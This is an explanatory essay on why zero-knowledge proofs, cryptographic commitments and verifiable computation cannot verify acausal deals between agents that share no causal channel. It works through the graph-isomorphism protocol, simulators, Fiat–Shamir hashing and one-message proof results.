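# Why zero-knowledge proofs and cryptographic commitments require a causal channel between agents

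## Deals without contact, and the three cryptographic tools

An acausal deal is a bargain between agents that exchange nothing. Each agent does its part because it predicts that the other will do likewise. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, where it is usually called acausal trade. An obvious worry is that neither agent can check on the other. Cryptographers have spent some forty years on ways for strangers to check each other's claims, and three of their tools look relevant: zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic commitments and verifiable computation. Whether any of them could secure an acausal deal depends mainly on whether the tool requires something to travel from one agent to the other.

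### Agents that never meet

*Acausal Trade*, a wiki article on the online forum LessWrong, describes two agents that each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. They might be outside each other's light cones, too far apart for even a light signal to pass between them, or in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. The article starts from Douglas Hofstadter's notion of superrationality, in which players who cannot talk assume that the others reason as they do, and pick whatever would be best if everyone picked alike. Acausal trade extends this to agents that can differ in design and goals, and each may have to estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists.

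Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of posts on the subject, models the setting as *N* rooms. The agent in room *i* exists with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and tries to maximise its own utility *u<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how well things go by its own standards. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it may accept a lower *u<sub>i</sub>* to raise the utility of an agent elsewhere. The agents never interact, and they may not know how many rooms there are or exactly what the other agents want. In a deal, the agent in room 1 spends resources on something that the agent in room 2 values, expecting that room 2 holds an agent doing the reverse. If room 2 is empty, or its occupant takes the benefit and gives nothing, the agent in room 1 ends up worse off and never finds out.

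So the deal rests on prediction. LessWrong names four ways in which one agent might predict another:

- The agents might know, or guess, each other's mental architecture. For programs this means the source code.
- They might know that their architectures are identical or similar, so that each can treat its own reasoning as a rough model of the other's.
- One agent might emulate the other, that is, run the other's program or a copy of it on its own hardware, or else work out the other's behaviour analytically.
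- An agent might know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources, and ask what policy would be best for such a thing.

According to the same article, agents in a truly acausal trade cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They cooperate because each knows that the other can "somehow" predict it very well. An agent might try to cheat by letting the other side commit and then backing out at the last moment. The article's answer is that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this too and would not have cooperated. That is a fair answer if the partner predicts well, but it leaves open how an agent could find out that its partner does.

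### The running example

Put two agents, A and B, into a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play once. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs (A's first) are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the game as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff of a lone defector, R that of mutual cooperation, P that of mutual defection and S that of a lone cooperator. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair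 of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

In Armstrong's terms, there are two rooms here, both certainly occupied, and both occupants know the payoffs. These assumptions favor the deal because they remove any doubt about whether the partner exists or what it wants, leaving only doubt about what it will do.

Suppose that A and B are programs, and that each follows the policy that Duclaux and colleagues phrase as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate". They work in open-source game theory, which studies programs that read each other's source code before they choose. In that setting, cooperation in a single round can be stable. The simplest program that achieves it cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points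 out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem with agents that reason about what they can prove about each other. These agents can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

All of this assumes that each program can see the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if programs learn nothing about their opponents, the equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. For A and B, that means mutual defection.

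The theorem does not refute acausal deals, however. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs while the other's program stays fixed, but a believer in acausal deals holds that A should not treat B's choice as fixed when A's own choice is evidence about it. If A thinks that B's choice will match its own with probability *p*, whichever A picks, then cooperating is worth 3*p* to A and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, does not allow this reasoning, but the decision theories that LessWrong associates with acausal trade do. Even under those theories, A needs a reason to put *p* that high. If A could verify that B's program matches A's choice, *p* would be close to 1.

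### Three ways to check a stranger's claim

A zero-knowledge proof has a prover, which makes a claim, and a verifier, which checks it. The prover holds a witness, the secret information that makes the claim easy to check. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, uses the example of a network of nodes and the claim that some path around it touches each node exactly once. The ordinary proof is to show such a path, which is the witness. In the original, interactive kind of zero-knowledge proof, the prover and the verifier instead exchange messages that convince the verifier a path exists without revealing it. A property called soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a prover can get a false claim accepted only with small probability. For A and B, the claim would be something like "my program cooperates with any program that cooperates on the same condition",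 and the witness would be the program itself, which stays secret. Secrecy matters because an agent that reveals its whole code also reveals anything else in it, such as how large a threat would make the agent give in.

A cryptographic commitment is a message that fixes a value but keeps it hidden until the sender reveals it. Crépeau, in *Commitment*, describes two phases. By the end of the first, the sender can no longer change the value, and the receiver has learned nothing new about it. In the second, the sender supplies the extra information the receiver needs to work out the value. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* compares this to handing over a locked box and later the key. This assures the receiver that the sender fixed the value before anything that happened between the two phases. A and B could each commit to a choice, or to a fingerprint of a program, before seeing anything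 of the other's.

Game theorists use "commitment" in a different sense. A strategic commitment removes or penalises an agent's option to act differently from what it said, as when a general burns the bridges behind his own army. A cryptographic commitment, like a locked box with "cooperate" inside, stops the sender from later claiming that the box held "defect", but the sender can still defect. LessWrong's description of acausal trade as both agents committing to cooperate refers to strategic commitment.

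Verifiable computation lets one party check work that another has done. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, surveys a setup in which a verifier sends a program and an input to a prover, and the prover sends back an output with either a certificate or answers to the verifier's questions. The verifier checks the claim "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output". It has to know the program, the output, and the input or at least a fingerprint of it, but it can catch a wrong output without running the program again. Other versions hide the program as well. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the idea to the large language model DeepSeek-V3, so that a provider can return a proof along with the model's answer and keep the model's parameters secret. For the largest models, this is still far too slow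 and expensive for commercial use, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). This is a weak objection here, because a thought experiment about agents that model each other across a multiverse can also assume that they have computing power to spare. A would like B to run B's program with A's program as the input, and to send a proof that the output was "cooperate".

These tools would appeal to someone worried about acausal deals because they replace trust in a stranger with a check. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, remark that the verifier does not need to trust the machine it deals with, or even know that machine's program; it only needs to trust its own coin tosses. A would need no record of B's past conduct, no means of punishing B and no court. B could also combine the tools by committing to its program, proving that the committed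 program cooperates conditionally, and proving that a given output came from that program. A would then know much more about B, though not whether B acts on the output.

In that sketch, though, B keeps sending messages to A, and the agents in an acausal deal have no channel for doing so. Goldwasser and colleagues include such a channel in their formal definition of an interactive protocol, where two machines are joined by a pair of communication tapes and each reads what the other has written.

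### What counts as a causal channel

A causal channel is any physical route by which one agent's state can affect what another receives. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes one-way routes, such as a radio beacon that never gets a reply, and delayed ones, such as a letter in a vault that someone opens a thousand years after the writer's death. The route can also run through a third party, as when a traveller visits A and then describes A to B. Reading an opponent's source code before a game counts too, so the programs of open-source game theory do not make acausal deals in the strict sense, even though they never negotiate. There is a channel from A to B if changing A, while holding fixed everything that does not depend on A, could change what reaches B.

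A common past does not pass this test. Someone who has read one copy of a book knows what is in another copy from the same print run, but a note pencilled in the margin of one does not appear in the other. The same is true of two agents that left the same factory with the same design. Their likeness may give each of them excellent grounds for predicting the other, but it comes from earlier causes that shaped both. If A quietly rewrites its own program after leaving the factory, nothing B receives will change.

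Suppose that A existed first and published its program, and that B's builders later stored a copy in B's memory. This creates a delayed, one-way channel from A to B. It gives B evidence of what A was like at the time of publication, but not of any changes A has made to itself since. LessWrong's description of acausal deals is looser than the strict definition, because it includes a case in which one agent exists in the other's future. In that case, the earlier agent may be able to leave something for the later one to find.

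The thesis to test is that all three tools need a causal channel from the agent making a claim (the prover) to the agent checking it (the verifier). Each tool works by sending the verifier something that depends on what the prover has or does: an answer, a sealed value, or a proof about a computation. If nothing like this can reach the verifier, it has only what it could have worked out alone. This is an inference from how the tools work, and it has to be made separately for each one because they do not all use messages in the same way.

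The thesis is about verification, not prediction. Without hearing anything from B, A may have good grounds for expecting B to cooperate, such as a shared design or an emulation of B. If those grounds lift *p* above 5/7, and if A is entitled to treat its own choice as evidence about B's, cooperating is still the better bet. To show that acausal deals are irrational, one would have to show that one of those two conditions fails, and the absence of a channel for cryptography does not settle whether either one holds.

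## Why a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the one who set the challenge

B's claim to A would be about a program, but the mechanism is easier to see with a claim about two small graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives a zero-knowledge proof that two graphs are isomorphic. It also shows that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short and easily checked proof has a zero-knowledge proof. That would include B's claim about its program, if it has such a short proof.

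### One round on four vertices

Take two graphs on the vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4:

- *G*<sub>0</sub> has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.
- *G*<sub>1</sub> has the edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3.

Both are paths, and the relabelling φ that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3 turns *G*<sub>0</sub> into *G*<sub>1</sub>. This φ is the witness. B, the prover, knows it. A, the verifier, knows only the two graphs. One round of the protocol goes like this:

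1. B picks a random relabelling π, applies it to *G*<sub>1</sub> and sends A the scrambled graph *H*. Say π sends 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 2 and 4 to 1. Then *H* has the edges 1–4, 1–3 and 2–3.
2. A flips a coin and sends B the result, 0 or 1. This is the challenge: A wants to see a relabelling that turns *G*<sub>0</sub> (or *G*<sub>1</sub>) into *H*.
3. If the challenge is 1, B sends π. If it is 0, B sends the combined effect of φ and then π, which takes 1 to 4, 2 to 1, 3 to 3 and 4 to 2.

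A applies the answer to the graph it asked about and checks that the result is *H*. With challenge 0, the edge 1–2 becomes 4–1, 2–3 becomes 1–3, and 3–4 becomes 3–2. These are the edges of *H*, so B passes.

A sees only one of the two possible answers for each *H*. Either answer alone is a random relabelling that A could have drawn itself. With both, A could map *G*<sub>0</sub> to *H* and then *H* back to *G*<sub>1</sub>, which would give it φ. So B has to draw a fresh π every round.

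Four vertices have only 24 relabellings, so here A could find φ by trying them all. That is hopeless for large graphs, but much better methods exist. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) describes the problem as easy in practice with existing software, and László Babai's algorithm of 2016 solves even the worst cases in quasipolynomial time, slightly slower than what computer scientists count as efficient. There is no consensus that the problem is hard, according to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The problem is still a good example, but φ may not stay secret in practice, so what follows assumes graphs for which A cannot find φ alone.

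Completeness means that if the claim is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability. Here the probability is 1, because B can use φ to answer either challenge. The protocol is also sound, meaning that no prover is likely to get a false claim accepted. For example, if *G*<sub>1</sub> were a star with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4, no relabelling would turn it into the path, because one vertex of the star has three edges and no vertex of the path has more than two. If B claimed otherwise, it could meet only challenge 0 by sending a scrambled path, only challenge 1 by sending a scrambled star, and neither challenge by sending any other graph.

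B has to choose *H* before A flips the coin, so a cheating B passes the round with probability at most 1/2. If A flips a fresh coin each round, a cheating B passes *k* rounds with probability at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is one in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

Much the same is true if the graphs are isomorphic but B does not know φ. If B could answer both challenges for the same *H*, it could compute φ from the two answers. So if B cannot compute φ, it can prepare for only one challenge per round and must guess which one A will send.

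### Making the transcript backwards

Zero knowledge protects the prover. The definition rests on a simulator, an efficient algorithm that produces realistic transcripts without the witness. Write *V*\* for any efficient strategy that a verifier might follow, including one that breaks the rules. A proof is zero-knowledge if for every *V*\* there is a simulator *S* such that, for every true claim *x*, the following two things look alike:

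- what *V*\* sees when it talks to the real prover about *x*, meaning its own coin flips and the messages it receives
- what *S* outputs when it has *x* and nothing else.

Real and simulated transcripts "look alike" if any efficient test that outputs 0 or 1 has almost the same probability of outputting 1 on each. As claims get longer, the difference between the two probabilities has to shrink faster than one over any fixed power of the length. If the two distributions are exactly equal, cryptographers call this perfect zero knowledge. Either way, whatever the verifier could work out after the conversation, it could also have worked out by running *S* without the prover.

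For the graph protocol and an honest A, the simulator is short:

1. Flip a coin to choose the challenge, 0 or 1.
2. Draw a random relabelling ψ.
3. Apply ψ to *G*<sub>0</sub> if the challenge is 0, or to *G*<sub>1</sub> if it is 1, and call the result *H*.
4. Write down *H*, then the challenge, then ψ.

Suppose the coin gives 0 and ψ takes 1 to 4, 2 to 1, 3 to 3 and 4 to 2. Then *H* has the edges 1–4, 1–3 and 2–3, and the record is identical to the one from the live round with challenge 0, even though the simulator never used φ. More generally, a live round has 24 equally likely choices of π and two of the challenge, which gives 48 equally likely records. The simulator's 24 choices of ψ and two of the challenge give the same 48 records with the same probabilities.

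A dishonest verifier might choose its challenge by looking at *H* instead of flipping a coin. To handle this, Goldreich and colleagues have the simulator run the verifier's program as a subroutine. The simulator guesses a challenge, builds *H* to fit, and feeds *H* to the program. If the program outputs the guessed challenge, the simulator keeps the round; otherwise it discards the round and tries again. *H* doesn't reveal which graph it came from, so the guess is right half the time. Each round therefore takes two tries on average, and twenty rounds take about 40. A live prover without φ has the same even chance in each round, but it has to be right 20 times in a row because A remembers the failures.

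So what convinces A is the order of events:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live round | B fixes *H* | A picks the challenge | B answers |
| Simulated round | *S* picks the challenge | *S* picks the answer | *S* computes *H* |

A knows that it had *H* before it flipped the coin. The record would list *H* first even if the coin flip had come first, so someone who has only the record cannot tell the actual order.

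The simulator even works on false claims. Given the path and the star, the same four steps produce rounds that pass A's check, although no honest prover could exist. In *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Goldreich and Oren (1994) explain why a simulator must sometimes produce accepting transcripts for false claims if the problem is too hard for the verifier to solve alone. The definition of zero knowledge doesn't restrict what a simulator does with a false claim. But if a simulator never produced an accepting transcript for one, the verifier could decide whether a claim was true without a prover, by running the simulator and checking its output.

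### What a recording is worth

Quisquater, Guillou and Berson (1990), in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, tell this as a story about a cave. The entrance forks into two passages that both seem to be dead ends, but a magic word opens a wall between them. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter, without saying the word, that he knows it. He walks alone down one of the passages. The reporter then comes as far as the fork, flips a coin, and calls out which side Mick should come out on. They film this forty times, and Mick comes out on the correct side every time. Without the word, he would have had about one chance in a trillion of doing this.

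A jealous reporter from another network cannot get Mick, so he hires a lookalike actor. The actor does not know the word, so about half the scenes go wrong. The reporter cuts those and keeps filming until he has forty good ones. In court, the judges and their experts cannot tell the two tapes apart. The first reporter is right to be certain that Mick knows the word, but he has no way to convince anyone else.

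A can use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident to be that B has the witness. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If A starts out 10 per cent confident, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A then plays 20 live rounds, and B passes them all. The probability of this is 1 if B has the witness and at most 2<sup>−20</sup> if B does not, so the likelihood ratio is at least 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. The odds rise to at least 116,500 to 1, and A's confidence to more than 99.999 per cent.

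Now suppose A makes the transcript alone, using the simulator. It will show 20 passed rounds whether or not B has the witness, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and A's probability that B has the witness stays at 10 per cent. Making more transcripts, or longer ones, does not change this.

How much a recording convinces a third party depends on how much that party trusts whoever made it. Suppose C also starts out 10 per cent confident that B has the witness, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A is honest and would hand over only a genuine session that B had passed. If A is dishonest, A would hand over a fake whether or not B has the witness. C is therefore certain to get a tape with 20 passed rounds if B has the witness, and has just over a 10 per cent chance of getting one if B does not, almost entirely because A might be dishonest. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which raises C's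 confidence to about 53 per cent. Using 40 rounds instead of 20 would leave that figure almost unchanged, because extra rounds only reduce the chance that B was lucky, and C's doubt is about A. C is in effect relying on A's testimony, and to do better would have to be there and flip some of the coins.

As Quisquater and colleagues point out, the jealous reporter and the actor could also fake the tape without cutting anything, by agreeing beforehand on a list of forty lefts and rights. The reporter would pretend to choose at random, and the actor would always know where to go. So the first reporter's confidence also depends on Mick not knowing the coin flips in advance.

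This is a problem for acausal deals, where each agent is supposed to predict the other very well. If A took its challenges from a program that B could run, B could work out all 20, build each *H* to fit, and pass without knowing φ. Even with a perfect channel between them, A would need a source of randomness that B could not predict. Goldreich and Oren prove a related result, that if the verifier uses no randomness, zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems it could have solved alone.

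### No messages, one message, two messages

In an acausal deal, nothing from the prover, B, reaches A. When A decides whether a claim *x* is true, its decision can therefore depend only on *x* and its own coin flips *r*, so it is some function *D*(*x*, *r*). Completeness requires *D* to accept true claims with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Soundness requires it to accept false claims with a probability of at most ε, whatever the prover does. Because *D* doesn't depend on the prover, a *D* that meets both requirements lets A tell true claims from false ones alone, with small error. If *D* is also efficient, the problem belongs to BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer with random coins can solve quickly and with small error.

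Conversely, as Goldreich and colleagues remark, every problem in BPP has a perfect zero-knowledge proof in which the prover does nothing. A needs a channel from B, because if A could send challenges to B but got no replies, *D* would still depend only on *x* and *r*.

This argument limits what an efficient A can learn about mathematics. With unlimited computing power, A could find φ by brute force. But A mainly wants to know about B, which requires a slightly different argument. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether B's program cooperates, and in which everything that reaches A is the same. A must then accept the claim "B cooperates" with the same probability *q* in both worlds. Completeness requires *q* to be at least 1 − ε, and soundness requires it to be at most ε. Both cannot hold if ε is below 1/2, however powerful A's computer is. Any other grounds for predicting B, such as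 a common past, belong in A's prior, the 10 per cent of the earlier example, and the cryptography adds nothing to them.

Suppose instead that B can send A a single message. B can then prove the claim by sending φ, which A can check, but this reveals the secret. Goldreich and Oren show that in the plain model, where the parties share no trusted string from an earlier setup, one-message zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems in BPP. With such a string, they are possible for other problems too.

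The proof turns the simulator into a decision procedure, A. This procedure runs the simulator, which outputs a message from the prover and coin flips for the verifier. It then discards those flips, makes new ones, and checks the message against them.

- If the claim is true, the simulated message is as good as a real one. A real prover has to write its message without seeing the verifier's coins, so the message must pass for nearly all of them, including the new ones.
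- If the claim is false, soundness guarantees that any message at all will fail for nearly all coin flips.

So A can settle the question without B. This trick does not work in the graph protocol, because B's answer depends on a challenge that A chose after seeing *H*. If A changes the challenge, it needs a new answer from B.

In a two-message proof, A asks a question and B replies. Goldreich and colleagues have a proof of this form for the opposite claim, that two graphs are not isomorphic. A secretly picks one of the two graphs, scrambles it and asks B which one it was. A sufficiently powerful B can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but can only guess if they are, because the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either. An honest A learns nothing from the reply except that B got it right, since A already knew the answer.

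A dishonest A could learn more. If A got a scrambled graph from somewhere else and wanted to know which of the two graphs it came from, A could send it as the question, and B's reply would reveal which. The original definition of zero knowledge does not cover information that the verifier had before the conversation, so Goldreich and Oren use a stronger definition, auxiliary-input zero knowledge. The verifier may start with any extra information, the simulator gets the same information, and the two kinds of transcript must still look alike.

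Under this definition, two-message proofs also exist only for problems in BPP, because A can again test the claim without B. A flips its coins, works out an honest question, and gives the simulator only the question, as if a dishonest verifier had picked it up elsewhere. A then checks the simulator's reply against its coins. If the claim is true, the reply must be as good as B's. If the claim is false, the simulator will fail by soundness, since, like a cheating prover, it sees the question but not the coins behind it.

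Goldreich and Oren explain that their reasoning about the two-message case works for the stronger definition but does not carry over to the original one. For the original definition, Barak, Lindell and Vadhan (2004), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge*, rule out two-message proofs for the hardest problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), but only under unproven assumptions about complexity and only for proofs in which the verifier always accepts true claims. The Goldreich–Oren results need no unproven assumptions and also hold for arguments, a weaker kind of proof that prevents cheating only by provers with limited computing power.

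If A and B played all 20 rounds of the graph protocol at once, they would need only three messages: B would send 20 scrambled graphs, A would send 20 coin flips, and B would send 20 answers. A cheater would still pass with a probability of only 2<sup>−20</sup>, but the simulator would have to guess all 20 challenges together. That would take about a million tries on average instead of 40, and the number would double with each further round. Katz (2008), in *Which Languages Have 4-Round Zero-Knowledge Proofs?*, surveys what was known about reducing the number of messages. If the simulator may use the verifier only as a black box, feeding it messages and reading its replies, three-message zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems in BPP. The shortest proof he lists for graph isomorphism takes five messages.

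A recent paper gets around the one-message result by changing the definition of zero knowledge. *Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) does not require that a simulator exist, only that a chosen logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, have no reasonably short proof that none exists. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) compares this to a lock that may not be secure but that nobody can prove insecure. Opening the lock would prove it insecure, so in practice nobody can open it. Under three unproven assumptions, which Ilango considers very plausible, a prover can then send a single message, with no shared setup and no chance that a false claim will be accepted. The message keeps most of the protections of ordinary zero knowledge, but not deniability, because A can show it to C, who will be as convinced as A was. B must still get the message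 to A to prove anything to it this way.

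## "Non-interactive" proofs still have to be sent

Ilango's proof is one of many that cryptographers call non-interactive, meaning that the verifier doesn't have to reply. The prover still has to get the proof to the verifier, which is impossible in an acausal deal because the agents cannot interact. *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (De Santis, Micali and Persiano, 1988) imagines a prover who goes away for ten years and can reach the verifier only by post. Each time he proves a new theorem, he wants to convince the verifier in zero knowledge by sending a single letter that needs no answer.

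In the graph protocol, B convinced A by answering challenges that A had chosen. Without replies from A, the challenges have to come from something else. Cryptographers mostly use a random string that both sides already hold, or a hash function.

### A random string that both sides hold

*Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge and Its Applications* (Blum, Feldman and Micali, 1988) introduced the first of these substitutes, now called a common reference string. Prover and verifier both hold the string before the proof is made, and both trust that someone generated it properly. In the simplest case it is a row of random bits. B uses the string to write a proof, and A checks the proof against it. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the two parties could watch a lottery or sunspots together before the prover leaves, or look up the RAND Corporation's published tables of random digits.

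Both papers also rely on unproven assumptions about what is hard to compute. Blum and colleagues assumed that nobody can efficiently tell a product of two primes from a product of three. De Santis and colleagues needed only the weaker assumption that it is hard to tell whether a number is a square modulo a product of two large primes.

A later construction by Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, which Ilango describes, shows more clearly what the shared string does. It uses a generator that stretches a random seed of *n* bits into 2*n* bits that look random. The shared string σ is also 2*n* bits long. B proves the statement "either my claim is true, or σ is an output of the generator", using a kind of proof that hides which half B has a witness for. The second half is a decoy. The generator has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> outputs, out of 2<sup>2*n*</sup> strings of that length, so a truly random σ is an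 output with probability at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which is less than one in a trillion for *n* = 40. The decoy is therefore almost certainly false, so B's claim has to be true.

The simulator makes its own σ by picking a seed and running the generator on it, then uses the seed as a witness for the decoy. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting string and proof from real ones. As in the graph protocol, the simulator succeeds because it can choose first what a live prover has to accept from elsewhere.

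Anyone else who makes the string this way and keeps the seed can prove any statement, true or false, so A has to trust whoever made the string. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) accordingly defines a non-interactive proof as three algorithms: a prover, a verifier and a generator that samples the string. Ilango, like earlier cryptographers, calls trusted setup a limited form of interaction. De Santis and colleagues argue that the parties need at least some shared randomness.

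### A hash in place of the challenge

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string that looks random, and in practice nobody can predict the output without computing it. Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *How To Prove Yourself*, showed how to use a hash function in place of the verifier. In the graph protocol, B would prepare all its scrambled graphs at once, hash them together with the two graphs its claim is about, and treat the bits of the hash as A's coin flips. B would then send the scrambled graphs and the answers, and A would recompute the hash and check everything. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that elections need this so that voters can prove their ballots are well formed without a verifier being online at the time.

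A cheating prover can now retry in private. In 20 live rounds, it has about one chance in a million of passing, and A remembers its failures. With a hash, it can prepare 20 graphs, look at the bits, and start again if it can't answer them. After about a million attempts, which a computer can make easily, it will have a set of answers that A accepts. So B needs to include many more rounds. With 128, a cheater would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

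The hash also has to cover the claim itself. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes Schnorr's protocol, where the reason is easy to see. B claims to know the secret exponent *u* behind a public number *y* = *g*<sup>*u*</sup>, in a setting where finding exponents is hard. B picks a random *w* and sends *a* = *g*<sup>*w*</sup>, receives a challenge *e*, and answers with *z* = *w* + *eu*. A checks that *g*<sup>*z*</sup> = *a* · *y*<sup>*e*</sup>. If *e* were a hash of *a* alone, a cheat could choose *a*, compute *e*, choose any *z*, and finally solve the equation for *y*. The proof would pass even though the cheat doesn't know *u*. If the hash also covers *y*, the cheat has to choose *y* before it can compute the challenge.

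Cryptographers usually prove the method sound in the random oracle model, in which everyone has access to the same perfectly random function (*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, 2026). A real hash function is a short fixed program, so it is not random. According to the same paper, soundness in this model does not always carry over to real hash functions, though cryptographers generally treat such a proof as strong evidence.

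*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a result by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov about the Fiat–Shamir version of GKR, a protocol for proving what a computation outputs. For any hash function the protocol uses, they can construct a circuit for which it accepts a false statement. The circuit is tailored to the hash function, so the result does not show that ordinary uses are broken. It is more worrying for A, because B's claim is about a program that B's makers could have written with the hash function in mind.

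### Taking the setup from mathematics

Agents that have never been in contact might be able to use mathematics as their trusted setup. They cannot watch a lottery together, but both can compute the digits of pi, and both might come up with the same simple hash function.

They would first have to agree on what to use without discussing it. Even if both thought of pi, they would need the same number base, the same starting digit, and the same way of writing down claims and proofs. If they face four such choices, each with five equally natural options, there are 625 possible conventions, and two agents choosing at random have a 1 in 625 chance of matching. If B could send a message, this problem would be almost trivial. B could name its convention in the message, or A could try all 625, though that would give a false claim up to 625 chances to pass instead of one. Without a message, agreeing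 on a convention gains them nothing, because A has no proof to check.

Soundness with a common reference string means that for most random strings, a false claim has no acceptable proof, or none that a cheat could find. This guarantee is a probability over random strings, so it doesn't cover a single fixed string such as the digits of pi. The digits are also public, so B's makers can search for a false claim that has an acceptable proof with them. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) describes a stronger property, adaptive soundness, which covers cheats who choose their claim after seeing the string, but the string must still be random. A would have to assume that pi behaves like a random string in this protocol. That is plausible, but mathematicians have not even proved that each digit appears equally often in pi.

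Replacing a random common reference string with the digits of pi threatens B's secrecy more than A's confidence. A simulator for a common reference string generates the string itself, but it cannot choose the digits of pi. Since A can compute those digits without help, a proof that relies on them is a one-message proof with no setup, so Goldreich and Oren's theorem rules out zero knowledge for any problem that A could not solve alone. The same is true of a fixed hash function. B might still get some weaker kind of secrecy.

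If one factory built both agents, it could have stored a copy of the same random string in each for use in non-interactive proofs. The agents could use this string as long as they trust the factory. But the string, like the digits of pi, would be the same whether B now cooperates or defects, so without a message from B, it can't help A tell which.

### Searching for the proof instead of receiving it

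A non-interactive proof is only a string of bits. A could check every possible string, shortest first, until one passes, rather than wait for B to send the proof.

If the proof system has perfect soundness, meaning that no false claim has an acceptable proof, then a string that passes verification shows that the claim is true, wherever the string came from. But searching for such a string saves A no work. If A had a fast way to find them, it would have a fast way to decide the claims themselves. A would usually do better to look for the witness. Two graphs with 50 vertices have about 2<sup>214</sup> possible relabellings between them, and a zero-knowledge proof that they are isomorphic is normally longer than a relabelling, so there are even more candidate proofs to check.

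The search would also show A only that the graphs are isomorphic, not that B knows φ. Similarly, A could find a proof that some program cooperates with every program that cooperates on the same condition, but open-source game theorists already know that programs of roughly this kind exist. A needs to know whether B is one of them. To state a claim about B's program in particular, A would need the program or at least a fingerprint of it. If A cannot work out either from their common past, B has to send one.

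Many non-interactive proofs have only computational soundness, which means that acceptable proofs of false claims may exist but are too hard for an efficient cheat to find. Searching exhaustively for such a proof can therefore mislead an agent into accepting a false claim. For example, the path and the star from the graph protocol are not isomorphic. Suppose a hash supplies 128 challenges. There are 12 ways to draw the path on four numbered vertices and 4 ways to draw the star, so a cheat can choose from 16 graphs in each round, which gives 16<sup>128</sup>, or 2<sup>512</sup>, possible first messages. If the hash behaves like a random function, the cheat can answer the challenges for one message in 2<sup>128</sup>. That leaves about 2<sup>384</sup> acceptable proofs that a path is a star. An exhaustive search would find them, although nobody will come across one by accident.

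If A is powerful enough to run this search, it would find an acceptable string whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the transcripts A made with the simulator. If B is equally powerful, it could forge a proof, so A shouldn't rely on computational soundness even when B can send messages. This matters for acausal deals because the thought experiments often assume agents with enormous computing power. Such agents would need perfect soundness, or statistical soundness, where even a cheat with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of success.

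### Ilango's proof with no setup at all

Quanta Magazine reports that after Goldreich and Oren's theorem, cryptographers largely gave up hope of one-message zero-knowledge proofs without setup. Ilango comes close to such proofs by replacing the random string with a piece of mathematics.

B again proves "either my claim is true, or the decoy is". The decoy is now the claim that a certain logical formula can be satisfied, meaning that some setting of its variables makes it true. The formula comes from a list that anyone can compute, and no formula on the list can be satisfied. But there is no reasonably short proof of this from the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC. Ilango's candidate list starts from ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. Each formula on the list can be satisfied only if there is a proof of a contradiction from those axioms of at most a given length.

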